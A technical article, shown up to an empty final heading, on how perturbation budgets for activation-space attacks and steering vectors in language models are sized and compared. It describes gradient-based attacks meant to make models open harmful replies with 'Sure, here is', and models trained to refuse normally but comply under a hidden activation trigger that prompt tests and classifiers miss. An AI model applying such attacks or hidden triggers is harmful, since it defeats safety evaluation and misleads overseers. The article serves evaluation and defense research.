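# Choosing and comparing perturbation budgets in activation space

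## Activation perturbations and what fixes their size

A perturbation budget in activation space is a limit on how much a researcher may change a language model's internal state during a test. These tests examine the model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth or flatter the user, rather than what it is capable of. The researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs and checks whether the disposition changes. The size of the vector matters because a tiny one changes nothing, while a large enough one can force any output. The field has no agreed unit for that size. One paper reports a budget of 6 and another a budget of 0.06, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which allows the larger change.

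### Activations and the residual stream

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*. Models differ in the width of their activations and in their number of layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists a width of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and a width of 3,584 numbers and 28 layers for Qwen2.5 7B.

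Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The resulting running sum, one for each token, is called the *residual stream*. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 therefore remains part of the sum at every later layer, unless later updates cancel it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses this fact to split the effect of an added vector into the part that passes directly to the output and the part that comes from how the layers in between respond.

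The *activation norm* is the Euclidean length of an activation, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Each layer rescales the residual stream before processing it, a step called layer normalization. The original version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. A common simpler version only divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Doubling every coordinate of the residual stream therefore leaves the normalized vector practically unchanged, so the layer's computation depends much more on the vector's direction than on its length.

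Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation turns the activation by almost six degrees if its length is 100, but by about half a degree if its length is 1,000. The length of a perturbation divided by the activation norm, called its *relative strength* (written η), might therefore serve as a common unit.

### Steering vectors and optimized attacks

The simplest perturbation is a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that pushes behavior one way. Raj builds one for each of seven behaviors, among them sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Every example consists of a prompt with two opposed answers, one that shows the behavior and one that does not. Raj records the activation at the answer in both cases, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over all examples (900 for sycophancy, 204 for corrigibility, which is a model's acceptance of correction). During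 the test the model runs with

h′ = h + αv

in place of h, where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the *steering coefficient*. A positive α pushes toward the behavior and a negative α away from it. The layer and the strength at which a researcher applies and scores an intervention make up its *operating point*.

A steering vector tests only one direction, so a model that withstands it might still fail under a perturbation of the same length in another direction. An *optimized attack* searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, usually by projected gradient descent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the search space as a ball, where the attacker may add any perturbation with norm at most ε to each sample. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) formulate the same problem for activations in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes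 with Latent Adversarial Training*. They split the model into a lower part that turns the input into activations and an upper part that turns activations into outputs, and let the attacker add δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, between the two.

1. Run the model on the prompt up to the chosen layer and record the activations. Set δ to zero or to a small random vector.
2. Run the rest of the model on h + δ and compute a loss, a number that is low when the model produces the output the attacker is after.
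3. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each coordinate of δ how fast the loss would change if that coordinate moved.
4. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
5. If δ now lies outside the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then let the model generate text under the final δ and grade the text.

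For example, *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) searches for the δ that makes a model most likely to open its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". The search starts from zero and takes ten steps, each a quarter of ε. Four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the ball, and the other six can move along the edge toward a δ that makes that opening more likely.

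An attack of this sort is *targeted* because it aims at a particular bad output, whereas an *untargeted* attack only drives the model away from the right one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, combine the two aims in their attack on refusals, using a loss that falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely and as the refusal becomes less likely. Like Casper and colleagues, they use the attacks for latent adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly runs the search and trains the model to behave well despite whatever the search finds. A good share of the published budgets come from such training runs, and the question of how large ε should be is the same there as in a test.

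### Why a test perturbs activations, and why it needs a bound

The straightforward way to test a disposition is to write prompts and read the replies. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that this gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because testers cannot try every input. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues borrow their remedy from engineering, where builders test a structure under loads well above those it will carry in use. Perturbing a model's activations applies the same kind of overload. For models with public weights it is also a realistic threat, since anyone who has the weights can add vectors to the activations.

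Jiang and colleagues trained three small models to keep refusing harmful requests in ordinary use but to comply when a fixed vector is added to the residual stream at a middle layer. Prompt-based tests could not consistently tell the altered models from their safe originals, and neither could a classifier trained to detect refusal and compliance from the originals' activations. Adding the vector immediately distinguished them. The experiment proves that such models can exist, but Jiang and colleagues do not argue that ordinary training produces them, and they surveyed only five released models.

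Casper and colleagues work on activations because they are concerned about failures that nobody foresaw, rather than about an attacker with access to the model's internals. They expect these failures to be easier to trigger through activations, which represent concepts more compactly than raw text does. They also note that some activations cannot be produced by any input. A test that allows arbitrary activations may therefore find failures that no user could cause.

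Perturbations also need a bound because activations give an attacker so much control. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that altering the activations of a single token can dictate up to about a hundred of the tokens that follow. An attacker with that much control could make an honest model print a lie, or a refusing model comply, and the result would not measure the model's honesty or its readiness to refuse. A budget makes the test informative by separating models that fail only under large perturbations from those that fail under small ones, so the researcher needs a way to define large and small.

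### Why pixels were easier

Projected gradient descent and the use of ε for a perturbation's maximum size both came to language models from research on image classifiers, where the size of a perturbation had a fairly natural meaning. All pixels share a scale, commonly 0 to 255, which a classifier's designer cannot change, so a bound of 8 levels means the same for every pixel and every picture. Human sight also provides a limit that does not depend on the classifier. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) uses this kind of bound to attack measures of image similarity, clipping the change to each pixel, and shows examples in which the change is invisible. If a person cannot see any difference between two pictures but a classifier gives them different labels, the classifier has made a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing how it works internally.

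The norm of a pixel perturbation never exactly matched how people see the change. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows that an image can stay close to the original in pixel distance and still end up in another class or become unrecognizable. But researchers who doubted a pixel budget could always check it by looking at the images.

Activations have no shared scale, and people can't judge a perturbation by looking at it. Casper and colleagues note that pixels have comparable distributions, whereas each coordinate of an activation may have its own. The scale also differs between models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measured the length of function vectors, which are steering vectors that carry a task instead of a disposition. Their average length was 283 in the base version of Gemma 2, 20.5 in Llama 3.1 and 9.7 in Mistral. A perturbation of length 10 is therefore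 about as long as the average function vector in Mistral, but less than a twenty-fifth as long as the average in Gemma. Even so, steering papers conventionally report their coefficients in raw units, without correcting for the model, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

People can't look at a perturbed activation and judge whether it is "really the same" as the original. Casper and colleagues list among the limitations of their method that they could not interpret the size of a perturbation or choose it on principle. Researchers have tried several substitutes for human judgment. Some set the budget as a fraction of the activation norm. Others base it on how much activations vary on ordinary text, or on how far the perturbation shifts the model's output, which they often express as a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution over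 next tokens is from another. Others treat the budget as a setting to tune.

### What a bare ε leaves open

A number alone does not describe a perturbation budget. To repeat an attack, a researcher also needs to know the norm, the reference scale, whether the bound covers one token or the whole prompt, which layers and positions the attack perturbs, how long the search runs, and whether it fits a new perturbation to each prompt. Several of these choices change the permitted perturbation size by a factor of seven or more.

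**The norm.** Two norms dominate. The L2 norm is ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The L∞ norm is the size of the largest single coordinate. An L2 bound confines the perturbation to a sphere around the activation, an L∞ bound to a box. The corners of the box stick out a long way when the space has many dimensions. For a vector with d coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

and the right-hand limit holds exactly at a corner, where every coordinate sits at its maximum. With d = 4,096 the square root is 64. An L∞ bound of ε therefore allows an L2 length 64 times as large as an L2 bound of the same ε. In a narrower model such as Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 coordinates, the factor is 48, so an identical L∞ bound permits a longer push in the wider model.

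*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the best single step under an L2 bound follows the gradient, while the best single step under an L∞ bound follows only the gradient's sign. A signed step moves every coordinate by the same amount, whether the gradient there is steep or nearly flat, so it heads straight for a corner of the L∞ box. If a perturbation exceeds the bound, the attacker projects it back by shrinking the whole vector to length ε under L2, or by clipping each coordinate separately under L∞.

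Jiang and colleagues use both norms in one paper. One of their budgets is an L2 length of 0.06 times the mean activation norm, and another is an L∞ bound of 0.005 times the largest coordinate anywhere in the prompt. How these compare depends on how unevenly an activation spreads over its coordinates. In Gemma 2 2B, for the token that contains that largest coordinate, the longest perturbation within the L∞ bound has an L2 length of 0.5 percent of the token's activation norm if all its coordinates are equally large, and 24 percent if a single coordinate accounts for nearly all of the norm. If that token has average norm, the L∞ budget is between a twelfth of the L2 budget and four times as large.

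The norm also affects the *random control*, a random perturbation of the same size that researchers use to check whether an attack's direction matters or only its magnitude. In their L∞ experiments, Jiang and colleagues draw the control uniformly from the same box as the attack. Such a point has an L2 length of about ε√(d/3), or 37ε at 4,096 dimensions, compared with 64ε at a corner. If the attack is at a corner, it is about 1.7 times as long as its control. The mismatch nearly disappears under an L2 bound, because a point drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional ball almost always lies close to the surface. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem in their steering experiments by matching the actual lengths, which works under either norm.

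Many researchers state perturbation strength as a multiple of a length measured in the model, but they measure different lengths. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies by the norm of each token's own activation. Raj divides by an average over the tokens of a calibration set. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) takes the median norm at layer 42 of its model, which is 84.5, and applies that value everywhere. These rules agree for a typical token but differ for unusual ones. A token with three times the typical norm receives three times the usual perturbation under the per-token rule, but the usual perturbation under the other two.

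The gap is larger when the reference is the steering vector's own length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers fear in a vision-language model, reports activation norms of roughly 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24, and steering vectors of length 33 to 59 at the same layers. A coefficient of 1 therefore means a push about seven times larger if the unit is the activation norm than if it is the vector's length. Papers use both conventions, so a reported coefficient of 1 could mean either.

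A perturbation budget can limit the push to each token's activation or the combined push across the whole prompt. If each of n tokens receives a push of length ε, the pushes together form one long vector of length ε√n, which is about 7ε for 50 tokens. Jiang and colleagues score vulnerability per unit of perturbation, but the length they divide by covers all positions at once, so it grows with the number of tokens.

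*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) sets an L2 radius of 6. If this limit applies to each token, the total perturbation to a 50-token prompt can reach about 42. If it applies to the whole prompt, an evenly spread attack can perturb each token by at most 0.85. The search could instead put all 6 on one token, and Fort's result suggests that one well-chosen token may be enough.

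Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers at once usually gave better training results than attacking one, and they chose four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε. The perturbations accumulate because the residual stream carries each one forward. Ignoring what the intermediate layers do to them, four perturbations of length ε add up to a length of 2ε if they are at right angles to each other, and 4ε if they point in the same direction. So a study that reports "ε per layer" for four layers has two to four times the budget of a study that uses the same ε at one layer.

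Papers differ in which token positions they perturb. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* applies the same vector at every position of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues also perturb the prompt but not the reply, because their attacker and their model train on different replies to the same prompt. Raj starts where the prompt ends and the answer begins, so in open-ended generation a long answer receives more perturbations than a short one. Che and colleagues attack only the activations of one fixed opening line, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology", and not those of the question itself.

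Che and colleagues can train one set of vectors and reuse it with any prompt because the opening line is the same for all questions. A perturbation shared across all questions cannot carry the answer to any particular one, so if the model's answers improve under it, the knowledge must have come from the model. Jiang and colleagues fit a separate vector to every position of every prompt. For 50 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that means adjusting 204,800 numbers for each prompt. One vector copied to all positions has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and a steering vector with a fixed direction has one, its coefficient. All three could have the same ε per token, but the separately fitted vectors would be by far the strongest attack.

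The perturbations a researcher finds within the bound depend on the search. Jiang and colleagues use 10 steps for their L∞ attack and 16 for an L2 attack at the middle layer, while Che and colleagues count 600 forward and 600 backward passes for theirs. More steps make the search more likely to find a perturbation that breaks the model, even though the ball stays the same size, so a model that withstands 10 steps may fail at 100 with the same ε. Step size and target also affect what the search finds. Some studies restrict the attack further. Casper and colleagues, for example, clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest values in the current batch, to keep the attack away from activations the model never produces. With this clipping, ε alone overstates the range of perturbations available to the attacker.

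### Some published settings

The table collects settings from five studies, with two entries for Jiang and colleagues. Their second entry is a fixed vector, and the 16-step attack at the same layer has the same L2 budget. Raj first rescales the steering vectors at each layer to a common length, the mean over the seven behaviors, so a coefficient of 1 adds a vector of that length. Merzouk and colleagues chose their radius on Qwen3-8B and used the same value for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The values in the last column are in different units, so they can't be ranked against each other.

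| Study | Norm | Reference scale | Layers | Positions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, optimized attack | L∞ | Largest coordinate in the prompt | One at a time, across the depth of the model | Every prompt token, a separate vector for each | 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005 |
| Jiang and colleagues, fixed vector | L2 | Mean activation norm of the original model | The middle layer (13, 14 or 18) | Every token, the same vector | 0.06 |
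| Sheshadri and colleagues, attack on refusals | L2 | None (raw units) | 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own ε | Prompt tokens only | Chosen by a sweep |
| Merzouk and colleagues | L2 | None (raw units) | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Not given alongside the radius | 6 |
| Raj | L2 | Mean steering-vector length at the layer | One per behavior | From the start of the answer | Coefficients from −2 to 2 |
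| *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* | L2 | Median activation norm (84.5) | 42 | Every token | 1 |

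## The view that a fraction of the activation norm is a common unit

Dividing each budget by the norm of the activations it applies to would put the settings in the table above on one scale. The argument for this unit, relative strength (η), is that layer normalization rescales each layer's input, so the layer's computation depends on the perturbation's length relative to that of the original activation.

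### What the next layer receives

Let r be the length of an activation and u the unit vector in its direction, so that h = ru. A push of relative strength η is then δ = ηrs, where s is another unit vector. The simpler kind of layer normalization turns h into

N(h) = √d · g ⊙ h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates, g is the vector of learned weights and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. For the perturbed activation this gives

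N(h + δ) = √d · g ⊙ (u + ηs) / ‖u + ηs‖

and r has dropped out. Take two activations that point the same way, one ten times as long as the other. After pushes of equal η in the same direction, the next layer receives identical input from both. After pushes of equal raw length it does not, because the same ε amounts to a different η for each. The original kind of normalization behaves the same way, provided one subtracts the mean from both h and δ first. Later layers offer no way around this. In the equations that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives for a steered transformer, a normalization precedes each layer's attention step (which moves information between tokens), each feed-forward step (which processes every token separately) and the final output.

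A push at right angles to the activation turns it by arctan η. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the activation, so the formula describes random controls well. An attacker who can choose the direction can turn the activation slightly further by tilting the push backward, which also shortens the activation. The largest possible angle is then arcsin η.

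| Relative strength η | Angle from a perpendicular push | Largest angle from any push | Length after a perpendicular push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3.4° | 3.4° | 1.002 times the original |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 11.5° | 1.02 times |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 30° | 1.12 times |
| 1 | 45° | approaches 90° | 1.41 times |

At η = 1, the ball around the activation reaches the origin. Any budget above 1 leaves the direction unrestricted, because an attacker can cancel the activation and leave a small vector pointing in any direction, which the next normalization scales up to full size.

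A raw budget can also give different test results for two models that behave almost identically. Suppose an engineer multiplies by ten the weights of every component that writes to the residual stream. All activations become ten times as long, but the normalizations remove the factor, so the new model gives practically the same output as the old one on every prompt. A raw budget of 6 now allows only a tenth of the relative push, so the new model may pass a test that the old one fails. A relative budget scales with the activations and avoids this problem. Latent adversarial training with a fixed raw radius has the same problem, since training could reduce the loss partly by lengthening the activations. Under the simpler normalization, an engineer can also rotate the whole coordinate system and compensate in the weights. This doesn't affect an L2 budget, but it changes an L∞ budget because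 the box has different corners after the rotation.

### Coefficients a hundredfold apart

Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write in the tone of particular emotions. They took their steering directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into a sum of learned *feature vectors*. The coefficients that worked for twelve basic emotions ranged from 8 to 14 in Llama and from 200 to 1,200 in Gemma, with anger at 8 in Llama and 800 in Gemma.

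Presa and Oliveira attribute the gap mainly to the feature vectors, which all have length 1 in the Gemma autoencoder but can have any length in the Llama autoencoder. But their steering formula divides each feature vector by its length before multiplying by the coefficient, so the perturbation's length equals the coefficient in both models, and the feature vectors explain none of the gap. Even without that division, they could explain only about a factor of two, because their lengths in Llama run from 0.87 to 2.14. The remaining factor of about fifty would still have to come from differences in how long the models' activations are at the chosen layers and how readily each model responds. The function vectors described earlier are about 14 times as long in Gemma 2 as in Llama 3.1, which suggests that activation scale accounts for a good part of that remaining factor.

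The difference in scale probably does not account for everything. If the two models differed only in scale, the ratio of coefficients would be the same for every feature. The ratio is 100 for anger, 29 for confusion (coefficients of 14 and 400) and 18 for a feature that makes the prose show emotions instead of naming them (4.5 and 80). Dividing by the activation norm at each layer would remove the common factor, but the largest ratio would still be more than five times the smallest. Some of that spread is noise, since Presa and Oliveira chose the coefficients from coarse grids, and the paired features are counterparts only in behavior.

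*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of how models represent moral reasoning, argues more directly for the ratio. It uses coefficients of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model, calibrated to the same fraction of the mean activation norm. The norm at layer 10 of Qwen is about 430, which makes the fraction 0.14. The effects were qualitatively the same in both models, which the study takes as evidence that the ratio is what counts. This is modest support, because the effects might still agree qualitatively if one ratio were twice the other. In a case close to the engineer's rescaling, the study also reports that storing the weights in 4-bit precision inflated the activation norms to about 430, compared with about 50 in models at 16-bit precision, without changing the relative scale of an intervention. In a model with norms of 50, a perturbation with a coefficient of 60 would be larger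 than the activation itself.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* makes the strongest claim, that a fraction of the token's norm "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". It uses the same grid of fractions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The claim is right geometrically, since a perpendicular push of 0.2 times the norm turns any activation by 11.3 degrees. But the experiments do not settle whether a turn of 11.3 degrees has the same effect everywhere, because they pick the best strength separately for each concept and method.

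The same paper concedes that some of the methods it tests have "no directly comparable knob". Two of them interpolate between the original activation and an edited version. A third, introduced in *Angular Steering* (2025), rotates the activation within a fixed plane, so its setting is an angle. Relative strength therefore applies only to methods that add a vector.

A partial remedy, which works for any method, is to measure the change after the intervention, as ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which switches the language a model writes in, uses this measure. It found that many effective settings needed only modest changes, while large changes more often made the text unstable or degenerate. For a rotation by an angle φ, the measure equals 2p·sin(φ/2), where p is the share of the activation's length that lies in the plane of rotation. If p is 0.1, a 180-degree rotation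 moves the activation by 0.2 of its length, about as much as an additive push of η = 0.2, and turns the activation as a whole by only 11.5 degrees.

### Which length to divide by

The derivation uses the norm of the activation that receives the push, so dividing by each token's own norm gives exactly the intended η at every token. Many researchers prefer an average for the layer, which they can measure once and publish. Raj computes η = |α|m/r, where m is the common length of the steering vectors at the layer and r is the typical activation norm there, and reports η next to the coefficient at each operating point. The average has to come from the same layer as the push because norms tend to grow with depth. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives a norm of about 75 at layer 22 of one model and 188 at layer 24.

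When a perturbation is scaled to a layer's average norm, a token receives the intended η only if its own norm is close to that average. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much norms vary in seven models, using ten text collections that included news, fiction, code and scientific papers. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, at three quarters of each model's depth.

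| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

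At the last prompt token in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a budget of 0.06 of the mean norm can safely be read as roughly 0.06 of each token's own norm. A token whose norm is one standard deviation below the mean gets 0.065 of its own norm, and one whose norm is one standard deviation above gets 0.056. In Gemma the corresponding figures are 0.127 and 0.039, so some tokens get a perturbation more than three times as large, relative to their own norm, as others do. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the cause is Gemma's design, which also normalizes what each attention and feed-forward step adds to the residual stream.

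The middle column is large mainly because the first token of the prompt has an unusually long activation in Llama and Qwen models. Averaging over all prompt tokens can therefore distort the unit. If one token in a hundred were 94 times as long as the rest, the variation would be about 479 percent, as in Qwen2.5 7B, and the mean would be nearly twice the norm of an ordinary token. A nominal η of 0.06 would then be almost 0.12 for the other 99 tokens. Leaving out the first few positions or taking the median avoids this.

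*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports less variation, at most 14.6 percent in the later layers of eight models tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma 2 2B stayed below 13 percent at every layer, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva found 51 percent for Gemma 2 9B on the same questions. The models differ in size, so both figures may be correct, but neither is safe to assume for a new model. Even within Gemma 2 9B, the variation ranged from 17 percent on biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers.

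Dividing by the mean norm of the current batch (the prompts the model processes together) is convenient in training because it needs no separate calibration. But in tests, the same prompt can receive a different push depending on which other prompts are in the batch, so a result is repeatable only if the researcher also publishes how the prompts were batched.

*FearCaut-Qwen* rejects the activation norm and scales by the steering vector's own length, on the ground that a coefficient of 1 would otherwise garble the model's text. A smaller η would avoid that problem without changing the unit, since one steering-vector length in this model is η ≈ 0.14. Steering-vector length also doesn't give a constant relative strength at a coefficient of 1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports that unscaled steering vectors in the Qwen3 series ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation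 norm.

### Angle and length as separate quantities

Aparin and Gaintseva argue that a single strength, however one scales it, mixes two effects. Adding a vector changes both an activation's direction and its length, in proportions that depend on its original direction. They first asked which of the two carries information about a concept. For each model, they trained linear classifiers on four datasets for truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). One classifier received the raw activation, another received the same activation scaled to length 1, and a third received only the length.

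Scaling activations to length 1 changed classifier accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to chance. On SST-2 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 92.5 percent with the original activations, 92.4 percent with the scaled ones, and 53.4 percent with length alone. The pattern also held in Gemma, despite its widely varying norms. For these concepts, then, the information is in the direction. The datasets cover truthfulness but not refusal or flattery, which many tests of dispositions target.

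The paper also derives how long a push must be to reach a given alignment with a concept. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept direction before the push, and γ the cosine after it. The push must have length

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

where r is again the activation norm. Since r multiplies everything else, the required relative strength α/r depends only on the two cosines. That supports the relative unit, but it also shows what the unit leaves open. To reach γ = 0.5, an activation that starts at c = 0.2 needs η = 0.37, and one that starts at c = −0.2 needs 0.77.

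To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation until it reached a chosen γ, then multiplied its length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The figures below are multiples of the unsteered model's perplexity. The second column gives the additive η that would reach the same γ starting from a right angle.

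| Target cosine γ | Equivalent η | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20 percent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while scores on the steering task changed by at most 2.5 points across the four lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls whether the model can write coherently, and that researchers should set and report the two separately.

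The table supports this conclusion only within limits. At small angles the length hardly matters, and a model whose perplexity has risen 83-fold is ruined, even if that is the best column's result. The practical range for the second parameter is around γ = 0.5. Another result is in tension with the conclusion. When Aparin and Gaintseva added one fixed vector to every token and then restored the original length, perplexity stayed close to its value without the restoration, even though the two conditions again differed only in length.

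It is unclear why an activation's length should matter. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has room for both the concept and everything else the model needs at that token. Another possible explanation is that lengthening a steered activation reduces the influence of later updates, which the layers compute from a distorted input. Each layer normalizes its input, so the update it adds does not grow in proportion to the activation. An update of length 10 can considerably change the direction of an activation of length 20, but it hardly affects the direction of one of length 200.

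Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, instead call norm preservation essential. Their method rotates activations within a plane, and only at layers where the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt fall on opposite sides of the steering direction. When they swapped in the rotation formula from *Angular Steering*, keeping the layers and the angle setting the same, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in three models fell from 74, 85 and 68 percent to 3, 0 and 2 percent. They attribute the drop to the older formula's failure to preserve the norm, which they prove.

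In their proof, Dang and Ngo correctly show that the older formula changes the vector, but they wrongly infer that it also changes the vector's length. The formula keeps the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged and replaces the part inside it with a vector of the same length, so by Pythagoras the total length stays the same. For example, when the angle setting is zero, an in-plane part of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and both have length 5.

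The two formulas differ in what the angle means. The older one moves the in-plane part *to* the angle θ, while the new one turns it *by* θ from wherever it was. Dang and Ngo chose the θ that worked best for their own formula and used the same number in the older one, where it sets a different target. Models under the older formula kept refusing 97 to 98 percent of the requests, which looks more like the result of a push in an unhelpful direction than of a distorted norm. Since both formulas preserve the norm, comparing them cannot show whether preserving it matters. Aparin and Gaintseva varied the norm in their experiments, and their results favor letting it grow when the angle is large.

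For a budget, unlike a steering method, much of this dispute disappears at small sizes. An attack limited to η = 0.06 can turn an activation by at most 3.4 degrees and change its length by at most 6 percent, so one number bounds both. At η = 0.5, the limits are 30 degrees and 50 percent. Two attacks that use that whole budget may have quite different effects, so it makes sense to report the angle and the change in length that each produced.

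### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Any unit of length leaves out direction, which also matters. A perturbation along the activation leaves the next layer's input unchanged, whereas a perpendicular one of the same length rotates it. The effect of a perpendicular perturbation also depends on which way it points. Aparin and Gaintseva held the length and the alignment with the concept fixed, and rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15 to 21 percent when they rotated it toward random directions, and by 32 to 43 percent when they rotated it toward the directions in which activations vary most. Each of these averages covers only two cases, but the gap is about what one would expect if a model relies on some directions more than others.

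Defenders of this view reply that a budget only limits the size of an attacker's push, so it need not predict the effect of any particular push. An optimized attack searches the whole ball for the most damaging direction, so the direction is part of the result. If one model fails at η = 0.06 and another does not, the first has a harmful direction within that distance, and the search found none in the second. Pixel budgets work the same way. Random noise of 8 levels rarely changes a classifier's answer, but a carefully chosen pattern of the same size often does, which is why the attack is run.

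I think the reply works for optimized attacks but not for fixed steering vectors, because the researcher chooses their direction in advance, and one vector can be a much stronger test of a disposition than another at the same η. The reply also relies on the activation norm being a fair measure of scale for every direction in the ball. If a few outlier coordinates account for most of an activation's norm, a perturbation of 6 percent of that norm can be large compared with the combined norm of the other coordinates.

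## The view that natural variation in activations sets the scale

If a few outlier coordinates can account for most of an activation's length, the amount that activations vary between prompts may be a better scale for perturbations than their length. Suppose every activation at some layer is the sum of a fixed vector of length 100 and a part at right angles to it, of length about 5, that depends on the prompt. A push with a relative strength of 0.06 has length 6, which is longer than the part that depends on the prompt. The argument from layer normalization still holds, since the next layer receives an input turned by 3.4 degrees, but that is a large turn if natural inputs all lie within about three degrees of their average.

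### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of individual coordinates in a language model's activation vectors can have values 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, these outliers occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Their values hardly change with the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero severely degrades the model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs does little harm. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being large, but very little on how they vary.

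*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the outliers to one layer, whose normalization weights and feed-forward step amplify a particular token's vector. The residual stream then carries the amplified vector to later layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the input to such a feed-forward step works as a switch. Once that coordinate passes a certain value, the step produces massive activations. A budget tied to the largest coordinate can therefore jump from one layer to the next, even if most tokens' vectors have barely changed.

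A common definition of massive activations requires the largest coordinate to exceed 100 and to be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. In a model that meets this definition, the largest L∞ budget of Jiang and colleagues, 0.005 times the largest coordinate in the prompt, would let an attacker move every coordinate of every token by at least five times the median. If the ordinary coordinates follow a bell curve, the largest permitted perturbation is about 3.4 times the norm of an ordinary token's activation, which is enough to turn that activation in any direction. The study's two smaller budgets, 0.001 and 0.0005, would allow about 0.67 and 0.34 times the norm. In a model without massive activations, the same settings could be far stricter.

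Budgets based on the norm have a similar problem at the tokens with outliers. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one of them 1,000 times the median and the rest following a bell curve, the large coordinate provides nearly all the length. A push of 0.06 times the norm is then almost two thirds as long as the vector formed by the other coordinates, which are the ones that can vary with the prompt. Averaging norms over tokens spreads the distortion to the rest of the prompt, as in the Llama and Qwen models described earlier.

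### Standard deviations and whitening

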